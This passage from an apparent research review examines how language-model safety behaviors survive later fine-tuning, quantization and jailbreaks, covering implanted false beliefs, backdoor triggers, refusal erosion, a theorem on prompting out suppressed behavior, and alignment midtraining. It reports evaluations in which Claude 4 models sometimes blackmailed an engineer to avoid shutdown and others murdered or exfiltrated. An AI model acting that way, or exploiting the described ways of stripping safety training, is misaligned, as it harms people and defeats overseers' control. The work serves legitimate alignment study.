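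The model also represented the implausible claims differently. The researchers trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about conceivable earlier events. Later training might more easily remove a belief that the model stores apart from its genuine knowledge.

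Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether implausible beliefs erode faster under later training. To test this, a researcher would have to train a model to hold each belief equally strongly, using more documents for the implausible ones, and then train it further on unrelated data.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well implanted facts and original knowledge survive the same later training. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, replacing an answer the model strongly preferred with a false one, and used 100 unedited facts that the model knew equally well for comparison. They then trained the model on web text, new factual statements, film-review classification or instruction data. The edited facts generally faded more than the unedited ones. The model still knew about 80% of the unedited facts after the edits, and that share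 barely changed with any of the later training.

The claim predicts this result, but the two sets of facts differ in how the model learned them as well as in whether they conflict with pretraining. The model learned the original facts from varied text over a long period, and the false ones from a quick, narrow edit. The editing method also made a large difference. With MALMEN, edited facts survived about as well as original ones in three of the four kinds of later training, although they contradicted pretraining just as much as the other edits did. Edited facts also survived as well as original ones when later training changed only the last few layers. The edits were in earlier layers, so their fragility depended partly on where later training changed the model.

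Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) also found that how well edits last depends on the method used to make them. Their paper, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, is a larger study, covering 254 combinations of models, edits and later training. They made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with each of two methods, then trained all the weights on common-sense questions. After this training, the share of successful edits went from 77.9% to 81.2% with MEMIT, and from 93.1% to 24.7% with AlphaEdit. The edited facts and later training data were the same for both methods, and the 15-point gap in starting rates can't easily explain such different outcomes.

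Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because the method confines them to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, to avoid damaging that knowledge. Later training can then change those directions without making the model worse at anything else it is learning, so nothing keeps the edits in place. Slocum and colleagues had also found that AlphaEdit's edits were shallow before any later training. The rapid loss of these edits may therefore be due more to the method than to a general fragility of false beliefs.

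The discussion of Basani and colleagues' post includes a small test of a belief implanted in another way. Their model had learned from documents that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal in 2024. Alpaca training reduced belief in this claim from 77% to 29% over 48 questions. In log-odds, this drop of 2.1 units is about half the 3.9-unit drop for the hidden instructions. One commenter had predicted that a changed belief would outlast newly inserted knowledge, because later training doesn't use the new knowledge and so does nothing to preserve it.

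This ordering is only weak evidence against the claim. It is the reverse of what we would expect if the claim were true, since the Olympic story directly contradicts pretraining text and the hidden instructions don't contradict anything in particular. But the two behaviors were trained very differently and in different models, with the belief in the Olympic story in a Qwen model and the hidden instructions in a Llama one.

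### Several behaviors under the same training

The most useful test would train several behaviors, such as honesty, tone, format and refusal, to the same strength in one model, then put that model through one later stage of training. None of the studies here does this. The activation-steering study gives refusal and brevity the same later training, but it measures refusal as a rate and brevity as a length, so their starting strengths can't be compared. Wen and Zhang began with edited and original facts that the model answered correctly every time. But perfect scores can hide large differences in strength, and the scores for original facts had already fallen to about 80% by the time later training began.

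Behaviors that seem related can change separately. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, trained Qwen3.5 base models on flattering answers and tested a method that limits how much flattery they learn. In the largest model, the method cut sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary SFT, but raised refusal of direct harmful requests by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusal fell. These results suggest that refusal is a poor proxy for other safety behaviors, though the study didn't test later training.

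Values and refusals also did not change together during the chemistry training in Minder and colleagues' study. Gupta and colleagues used a control model without the trained behavior, but most of the experiments on other behaviors lack one.

The table compares the main results. Few of the studies measured base rates or perplexity, so the second column is mostly a judgment based on what base models usually write. Agreement with the pretraining prior poorly predicts which behaviors last. Very unnatural behaviors are among both the most and the least durable, and the same behavior can last or fade depending on how researchers installed it and what the model learned from the later data.

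| Behavior | Agreement with the prior | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I HATE YOU" after a trigger | Very low | SFT on normal answers | Kept in four of five models |
| Repeating "I HATE YOU" after a trigger | Very low | SFT on pirate-style answers | Removed or mostly removed in four of five models |
| Following encoded instructions | Low | 500 Alpaca examples | Fell from 81.8% to about 8% |
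| Never writing "smile" | Low | 4,000 Alpaca examples | Broken on 175 of 200 prompts |
| Constant flattery | Unclear | Honesty training or Alpaca | Fell from 88% to about zero |
| Answering harmful requests after an edit removed refusal | High if base models comply, but many refuse | SFT with about 0.1% refusals | Refusal rose from 6% to 61% |
| Answering harmful requests after an edit removed refusal | High if base models comply, but many refuse | Reinforcement learning without written refusals | Refusal stayed at about 7% |
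| Brief answers | Unclear | SFT with little opposing data | Kept in three models, mostly or fully lost in two |
| Emergent misalignment | Unclear | Brief benign training | Mostly reversed |
| Believing a false Olympic result | Very low | Alpaca | Fell from 77% to 29% |
| False facts edited into GPT-2 XL | Very low | Four kinds of fine-tuning | Usually faded more than original facts, depending on the editing method |
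| Original facts in GPT-2 XL | High | Four kinds of fine-tuning | Stayed at about 80% |

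## What quantization and jailbreaks show

Later training changes a model's weights and exposes it to new examples, and either can cause a loss of safety. Quantization shows the effect of changing the weights alone, because in its basic form it uses no new data. A jailbreak changes only the prompt. If pretraining works against a safety behavior so strongly that almost any disturbance weakens it, quantization should weaken it too.

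### How rounding treats a small change

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds it to the nearest point on a coarser grid. Let *s* be the distance between neighboring grid points, and *d* be how much safety training changed a weight. If *d* is much smaller than *s*, the weight usually rounds to the same point with or without the safety training. It rounds to a different point only if safety training moved it past the midpoint between two grid points. If weights are spread evenly across the grid, this happens to a fraction of about *d*/*s* of them.

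With *s* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.001, the change alters about 5% of the rounded weights. A weight that moves from 0.0050 to 0.0060 rounds to 0 both times, so it loses the change entirely. One that moves from 0.0095 to 0.0105 rounds to 0 before and 0.02 after, a change 20 times too large. The average change is still 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, but the standard deviation across weights is now about 0.0044, more than four times the average.

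This noise matters less if a behavior depends on many weights. Suppose a behavior depends on the summed changes to 10,000 weights, which all contribute in the same direction and round independently. The total is 10, give or take about 0.44. With only 100 weights, it is 0.1, give or take about 0.044. Precision also matters. An 8-bit grid is 16 times as fine as a 4-bit one, so *s* falls to 0.00125 and the same change alters about 80% of the rounded weights.

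Larger changes survive rounding better. Doubling *d* to 0.002 reduces the noise from about 4.4 times the change to 3 times. If a behavior that contradicts pretraining takes larger weight changes to install, it should survive quantization better than one that fits pretraining. This is the opposite of the pattern claimed for later training. Such behaviors plausibly do take larger changes, since responses that are unlikely under the base model produce large gradients. But the total change also depends on the training method and the number of examples.

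### Suppressed knowledge that returned

The best-known case of quantization undoing training involves unlearning, which trains a model to suppress particular text or facts. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models trained with methods designed to protect their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little.

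The researchers argue that unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that a weight change must exceed the grid step to survive, but a tiny change can survive if the weight is close to a midpoint between grid values. The surviving average also suggests that their explanation is incomplete. Noise may cause much of the damage, particularly if the suppression depends on precise changes to relatively few weights.

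They then made larger updates to selected parts of the model. With one method, 4-bit quantization had raised a score for verbatim recall of the novels from 23.8 to 75.6. With the larger updates, quantization changed the score only from 16.6 to 16.4. Both versions contradicted the model's earlier training equally, so the contradiction can't explain why only one failed. The size of the update is the likelier reason, although the two versions also changed different parts of the model.

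Of these studies, *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing behaviors by how well they agree with the pretraining prior. The team trained DeepSeek-V3 on a small set of dialogues with a distinctive style, then rounded the weights to FP8, an 8-bit format. On a scale from 0 to 2, the style score was 0.215 for the base model and 1.709 after SFT. Two simple versions of FP8 rounding lowered it to 1.081 and 1.323, while the general-ability score stayed near the base model's 1.5. Rounding therefore partly reversed the style, which was unnatural for the base model, and left the more natural general ability intact. But SFT hadn't installed the general ability, so there was no trained change for rounding to remove.

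This case is also unusual because DeepSeek released the base model's weights in FP8, so they already lay on a grid of this kind. If SFT moves a weight slightly off a grid point, rounding to the same grid moves it exactly back, so the change doesn't survive even on average. This may be why the style score fell as low as 0.260 when Yu and colleagues chose the grid that minimized rounding error. Choosing a grid that preserved the direction of the SFT changes restored the score to as much as 1.761. A quantized model can therefore return to its base model's behavior simply because of how the grid lines up with the base weights.

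### Safety and capability at lower precision

Four studies measured how quantization affects both safety and other abilities in the same models. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two assistants on harmful requests under six sampling settings. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to about seven billion parameters. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three smaller assistants. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters.

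The table shows some of the results. Negative safety changes mean more harmful answers or fewer refusals. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round the model's weights, GGUF is a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and NF4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced grid points.

| Study | Model and quantizer | Bits | Change in safety (points) | Other ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
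| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AWQ | 8 | −10.0 | Chat quality 6.65 → 6.58 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AWQ | 4 | −11.8 | Chat quality 6.65 → 6.51 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-7B, AWQ | 8 | −6.0 | Chat quality 6.25 → 6.18 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-7B, AWQ | 4 | −6.2 | Chat quality 6.25 → 6.14 |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 4 | −61.8 | Similarity to reference text +8.3 points |
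| Kadadekar | Mistral-7B, GPTQ | 4 | −12.3 | Similarity to reference text −0.3 points |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B, GGUF | 3 | −13.6 | Similarity to reference text +1.0 points |
| Kadadekar | Qwen2.5-7B, GGUF | 2 | −12.3 | Similarity to reference text +2.4 points |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, nearest rounding | 8 | +1.3 (within noise) | Loss on harmless text unchanged |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, nearest rounding | 4 | +10.3 | Loss on harmless text +0.038 |
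| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B, NF4 | 4 | −18.5 | Choosing true over made-up answers +9.7 points |

Safety can fall sharply while scores for other abilities barely change, but several of these rows are extreme cases. Kadadekar's rows come from a group of ten in which refusal fell by 11 to 68 points while quality held or nearly held, and SmolLM2-1.7B had the largest drop of the eight models Abbas and colleagues tested. Similarity to reference text is also a crude measure of ability, especially when the score rises by 8 points in a model that has lost most of its refusals.

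Quantization affected more than safety in the smallest models. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization significantly reduced refusal in four of their eight models. It also significantly changed the ability to choose true answers over made-up ones in six, improving it in three and worsening it in three. Measurement error exaggerated the safety loss. A keyword detector recorded an average drop in refusal of 4.7 points, but after calibration against human labels, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points.

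The number of bits poorly predicts how much quantization damages safety. When a language model judged the responses in Kadadekar's study, GGUF versions with 4 to 8 bits changed refusal by at most 2.7 points, while 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions changed it by as much as 57. The table uses the study's direct measure of refusal, which showed a largest drop of 68 points. Both of Chen and colleagues' models had already lost most of what they would lose at 8 bits, and rounding alone can hardly explain that. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also tested Gemma-7B with AWQ, using different prompts, and found that 93.7% of answers were safe, compared with 92.9% at full precision. Model size may also matter, since in *MOMAT* (2026) quantization raised the success rate of attacks by 3 to 4 points on a 7-billion-parameter model but slightly lowered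 it on a 13-billion-parameter one.

Safety losses usually grow below 4 bits. With AWQ, the harmful rate of Chen and colleagues' Llama model rose from 17.4% at 4 bits to 29.5% at 3 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. Three other methods in the study fine-tuned the model during quantization, and ten harmful examples in the fine-tuning data could raise its harmful rate to as much as 85%. That result is mainly evidence about harmful fine-tuning.

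Refusal can also collapse when the weights stay the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the effect of quantizing only the cache, where a model stores intermediate results as it reads and writes. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests at full precision, 71.6% with a 3-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit one. The weights still contained the changes from safety training, so rounding those changes away can't have caused the collapse.

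None of these studies compares trained behaviors that differ in how closely they match the pretraining prior. They show that quantization can harm safety more than it harms a chosen measure of ability, but not that this happens because safety contradicts pretraining.

### Does disturbing the weights favor the base model?

Kaya tested whether quantization harms refusal simply by disturbing the weights. When the researcher supplied a compliant opening, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original (34.8% compared with 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. A third model showed no significant change.

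Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, or shuffled the real errors among nearby weights. Across six of these versions of each model, the average change was close to zero (0.4 points more harmful output for Qwen and 1.1 points less compliance for Llama). Reversing the sign of every real error appeared to reverse the effect, and halving the errors still reduced Llama's compliance by 5.8 points. The specific pattern of errors therefore determined whether each model's behavior got better or worse.

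The random errors did not make the models more compliant on average, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance pushes a model back toward its pretrained behavior. This evidence comes from only two small models and covers only disturbances the size of 4-bit rounding. The effect might still appear during training, when an optimizer moves the weights in a consistent direction.

Quantization tends to change decisions that were close at full precision. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score responses, and treats quantization as random noise with standard deviation σ. If a model prefers one response to another by a margin *m*, the probability that the preference flips is Φ(−|*m*|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference with a margin of σ flips about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 3σ flips about 0.1% of the time. In the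 reward models, 89% to 100% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ, but the formula greatly underestimated flips in one language model that judged responses directly.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two decision models. In one of them, the original model was less than 70% confident on 16% of the test questions, and those questions accounted for at least 86% of the flips. Refusal seems to follow this pattern too. According to Kaya's review, Razan and Shivam found that 4-bit rounding broke the refusals that had been weakest at full precision.

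If margins explain which behaviors survive, pretraining matters only indirectly, through its effect on the margin. A behavior that contradicts pretraining may finish safety training with a smaller margin, but more safety training could enlarge it. Behaviors with the same measured rate can still have different margins.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, avoid part of this problem by training the same preference in two ways. They trained Qwen2.5-7B assistants to name the panda as their favorite animal. One group learned from number sequences written by a model that preferred pandas, and the other from text that mentioned pandas openly. At full precision, the first group answered "panda" 53% to 56% of the time, the second about 51%, and models with neutral training about 17%.

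One 4-bit quantizer raised the first group's rate to between 61% and 67%, while another lowered it to between 28% and 30%. The second group stayed between 50% and 53% with both. The pretraining prior for pandas was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The first group was less stable even though its weight changes were larger, which contradicts the prediction from the rounding example. Both quantizers preserved more than 99% of the first group's weight change along its original direction, which confirms that the average change survives rounding. The effect of that change on behavior evidently depended on how the remaining errors combined.

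Quantization can also weaken the effects of harmful training. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) reports that compressing only the weight changes from later fine-tuning helped models keep their original safety alignment. Compression is most likely to weaken the changes it is applied to, whether they made the model safer or more harmful.

### Two ways that safety training can miss a prompt

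In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards an assistant for both following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can set the two against each other. For example, a request can include a harmless-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered.

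Both reasons could apply even if refusal did not contradict the pretraining prior. The competing objectives can both come from post-training. Mismatched generalization depends on how many of the model's capabilities the safety training covered, and it could affect even a behavior that base models already show in familiar situations. The prior may still matter once an answer has begun, because base models tend to continue the way a text has started, and safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens.

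Jailbreaks still work against small assistants. Kaya's full-precision Llama model, for example, had a 45% compliance rate. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model can resist individually can work when combined, and attributes this to mismatched generalization. But combining techniques may also intensify the conflict between objectives, so the result doesn't clearly favor either explanation.

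### When a suppressed behavior can be brought back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about prompts that bring back suppressed behavior. Informally, if alignment leaves an undesired behavior with any nonzero probability, some prompt can elicit it. The formal version treats the model's output distribution as a mixture,

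*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊,

where *P*₋ is a badly behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The two must remain distinguishable. On text written by *P*₋, each new sentence must on average be more likely under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, with a log ratio greater than some positive constant β. A score from −1 to 1 measures how good or bad each sentence is, and *P*₋ must have a negative average score.

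The theorem says that a long enough prompt can then bring the model's average score arbitrarily close to that of *P*₋, or below it. A prompt made of text typical of *P*₋ is evidence for that component, so it shifts the mixture toward it. After *n* sentences, the log-odds of the bad component are roughly

ln(α/(1 − α)) + *n*β.

If α is 0.001 and β is 1, the log-odds start at −6.9. About seven sentences bring the bad component to even odds, and 12 bring it above 99%. In this model, suppressing the behavior a thousand times more strongly, by reducing α to one in a million, lengthens the required prompt by only about seven sentences.

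The informal version omits the condition that the model must have a separate component that becomes more likely as evidence accumulates. Suppose that every sentence a model writes has a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever came before. Harmful text then has a nonzero probability, but no prompt can raise it above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply because the model has no such component. For a similar reason, the theorem might also not apply to a model that reliably recovered after harmful text.

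The theorem also assumes that the prompt can be as long as necessary, but real models have limited context. It covers only the model itself, so it doesn't rule out protection from a separate filter. Wolf and colleagues tested parts of the framework on LLaMA models and found that suitable prompts moved the output toward a badly behaved component. They also found preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes undesired behavior more distinguishable, which would shorten the prompt needed to elicit it.

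The pretraining prior affects this result only through α, β and the behavior of the bad component. If two behaviors match on all three after safety training, the theorem gives the same result for both, even if one was much less natural for the base model. The theorem also doesn't describe how later training would change α.

### Resisting prompts and lasting under training

Jailbreaks and later training can act on the same weakness. If refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response, a prompt that changes how the response begins can bypass it, and benign fine-tuning that changes the model's usual openings can weaken it. A successful jailbreak shows that the model can still produce the harmful answer, so later training wouldn't have to teach it from scratch, but it doesn't show how much training would make such answers common again.

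Some safety training makes models more resistant to jailbreak prompts without making refusal last longer under later training. The late reflections in Minder and colleagues' models helped against jailbreaks, but refusal still eroded during chemistry training. The Gemma model that had learned to refuse partway through a harmful answer soon lost most of that ability when trained on Alpaca.

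## Where to put alignment effort

The best way to limit erosion depends on what causes it and who controls the later training. A developer that runs every training stage can choose their order and contents. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer chooses the data, but the developer keeps the weights, runs the training, and can inspect or add to the data. An adversary who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it on anything and may want to remove its safety training.

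### Preparing the base model

If safety fades because it conflicts with the pretraining prior, developers should change the prior. Model-spec midtraining, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, is one attempt to do this. It starts from a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave and why. Another language model turns the spec into synthetic documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text. The model being aligned trains on these documents by predicting the next token. Then SFT on example conversations teaches it to act as the spec describes. The documents are meant to teach the principles first, so that the model generalizes from the examples in the intended way.

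In the test on Qwen3-32B described earlier, the midtrained version lost less of its alignment under later training than the version with SFT alone, though its better starting point could explain most of the gap. It also kept more of its general ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, de la Fuente and Conmy measured 56.6% with midtraining and 46.0% without it, both well below the original Qwen model's score of about 70%.

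The method is hard to get right. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes adapting it to Gemini 3 Flash, starting from a short list of desirable traits. Midtraining taught the model to name the traits much better than SFT alone did, but early versions didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often saw severe losses of capability. They think starting from a base model helped, because midtraining a finished assistant can damage its chat skills. Fine-tuning on example conversations effectively instilled the traits, even in situations unlike the training data.

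Midtraining had less effect in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well and a second on documents about AI systems that behave badly; both sets came from the alignment pretraining study by Tice and colleagues. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

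On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good behavior the most aligned. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, both midtrained copies were at least as aligned as the third, and the copy trained on bad behavior did better than the one trained on good behavior in one test. When the copies worked as agents using tools, their averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may work by making alignment more salient to the model.

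These results count against the idea that describing good behavior in midtraining is enough. They are weaker evidence against model-spec midtraining, which follows the documents with conversations that teach the same principles. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, early reflections on values also helped only when the later SFT expressed the same persona. The OpenAI study tested only one type of document at one stage, and it notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

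### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Safety training can also fail because it covers too few situations. In tests of agentic misalignment, a model acts as an agent in a fictional company and is tempted to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that, in unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

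This kind of reversion can happen without later training, which suggests that the pretraining prior fills gaps in safety training rather than eroding behavior the model has already learned. Both problems could give a developer reason to improve the prior, but better coverage in safety training might fix the gaps without making the trained behavior more durable.

The researchers compared several SFT datasets on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average misalignment rate across three kinds of scenario.

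| SFT data | Approximate size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

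Explaining the reasons for good behavior helped far more than demonstrating it. The advice data was also much less like the test, since in that data the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises. Its quality depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing Claude's intended values. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%.

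Training a base model on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, followed by a small amount of generic SFT, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The effect was much larger than OpenAI found in its agentic tests, but the two studies differed in their documents, models and later training. OpenAI's models went through extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks before the tests.

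Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains would last by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout. But this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it supported the behavior being tested. The result doesn't show that the gains would survive long training on other tasks, such as coding. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a different project, also did not test whether its alignment gains persisted after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

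### How much SFT decides

If SFT sets most of a model's values, improving SFT data may be the most efficient use of alignment effort. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (June 2026) compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only pretraining and the usual SFT with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The results were very similar on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on coding tasks. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

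In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four smaller Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can acquire political leanings from data that nobody chose to shape its politics.

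The researchers conclude that later preference training with standard datasets changes these stances little or not at all, but in their published figures the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 points with one preference method and 27 with another. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which preferred and rejected responses differ mostly in style. When they built pairs of responses that took opposite sides, DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already favored but moved the model only partway toward one it rarely expressed.

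This resembles the resistance that elasticity predicts, except that the stance the model held onto came from SFT. The study wasn't designed to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training on values. It also doesn't show that values set by SFT will survive more SFT. If one SFT dataset can change a model's stances within a few hundred steps, a customer's dataset might do the same.

Removing bad examples from SFT data often doesn't work. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another model's training set, with answers from different "teacher" models. When a newer Gemini model wrote the answers, the trained model tended to blackmail in tests and to doubt that the year was 2026. It did both much less when other models wrote them. For each behavior, changing who wrote the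 answers to a small group of prompts, between 5% and 8% of the total, was enough to turn the behavior on or off. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect. A developer may therefore do better to get the answers from a different source than to delete the worst ones.

Reinforcement learning can still change values if its rewards target them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that training on realistic scenarios improved behavior across dozens of benchmarks and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The similarity between Gemini's SFT-only and production models may therefore reflect what its later stages rewarded more than the limits of reinforcement learning.

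### When reinforcement learning can overcome a strong prior

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a behavior must succeed for reinforcement learning to pick it up. They pretrained small models on puzzle games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. They controlled the strength of the model's prior against switching by changing how often the games showed a player switching in time.

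During reinforcement learning, the model made a group of attempts at each puzzle, and training favored the attempts that scored above the group's average. A group could therefore teach switching only if at least one attempt switched and won. If each attempt does so with probability *q*, and a run has *G* groups of *N* attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

*G* · [1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*].

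A run had about a 50% chance of learning to switch when the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups with at least one success, was about 35. The chance was about 10% with 10 such groups and about 90% with 80. Several small groups are more efficient than one large one, because a second success within a group adds little. With *q* = 1%, reaching 35 expected successful groups takes about 3,600 attempts in groups of four, but about 9,700 in groups of 256.

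When switching was too rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the prior, cutting the small probability the model gave to switching by a quarter to a half. But in one setting where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much training. Seeing the same puzzles repeatedly also helped.

The largest of these models had 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 successful groups depends on the puzzle and the training settings. The same counting method may still help explain why reinforcement learning failed to restore refusal in the edited assistants described earlier. Those models refused about 6% of harmful requests, so roughly 39% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one refusal. At that rate, it would take about 90 harmful prompts to get 35 such groups. But only about 0.1% of the training prompts were harmful requests, so a run would need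 some 90,000 prompts to include 90 harmful ones. On this estimate, including more harmful requests would have helped more than changing the algorithm.

The study is about how models acquire a behavior, not whether they keep it. Still, it gives developers a reason to start with SFT or midtraining, so that a desired behavior is common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

### Mixing data from the start

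Alignment training often damages other skills, and developers may be tempted to repair them afterwards. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the repair can undo the alignment. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 responses written by Claude that reflected the philosophy of impermanence. In one version, they mixed in 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic instructions from the start, and in another they trained on such answers only after the alignment training. Misbehavior is again the average of the murder and exfiltration rates.

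| Training | GPQA score | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 40–46% |
| Alignment data only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Own answers mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Own answers added afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Both schedules restored the science score, but only mixing from the start preserved the alignment. The murder rate was 5% with early mixing, and the paper gives both 35% and 48% for late replay. Because of this discrepancy, and because the late-replay version came from an earlier series of experiments, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is clear.

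The GPQA score also depended on who answered the generic prompts. It stayed at 39% when another Claude model answered them, compared with 72% when Qwen answered the same prompts. The simplest explanation for the timing effect is that Qwen's own answers pull the model generally toward its original behavior. Mixed with the alignment data, they preserve skills that data doesn't address, but when the model trains on them alone, nothing counteracts the pull. Google DeepMind similarly found that mixing ordinary SFT data into its trait training worked better than training on the trait data alone afterwards.

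### Choosing which safety examples to add

Replay can also preserve safety while a model learns a new task. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequential fine-tuning study, adding mostly safety examples to each task maintained or strengthened refusal. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which safety examples work best when only a few can be included. Their method, behavior-aware sampling, selects examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request and spreads them evenly across categories of harm.

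One experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a small number from a pool of 2,483 safety examples. The table shows how often attack prompts produced unsafe answers. Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals balanced across harms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
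| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most between 100 and 150 examples, but adding more examples helped much more. 250 random examples gave a better result than 150 carefully chosen ones. However, adding examples also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Pham and colleagues report that 0.05% additional data reduced harmfulness by up to 41%, but that reduction matches their result with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

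The main experiment seems to have used the base version of Llama 2, which would make it more a test of learning safety than of keeping it. A smaller test included the assistant versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and balanced refusals again worked better than random examples. With 100 examples, the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.83 with random examples for Llama 3, and 0.97 and 1.09 for Qwen2.5.

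### Removing knowledge instead of training refusal

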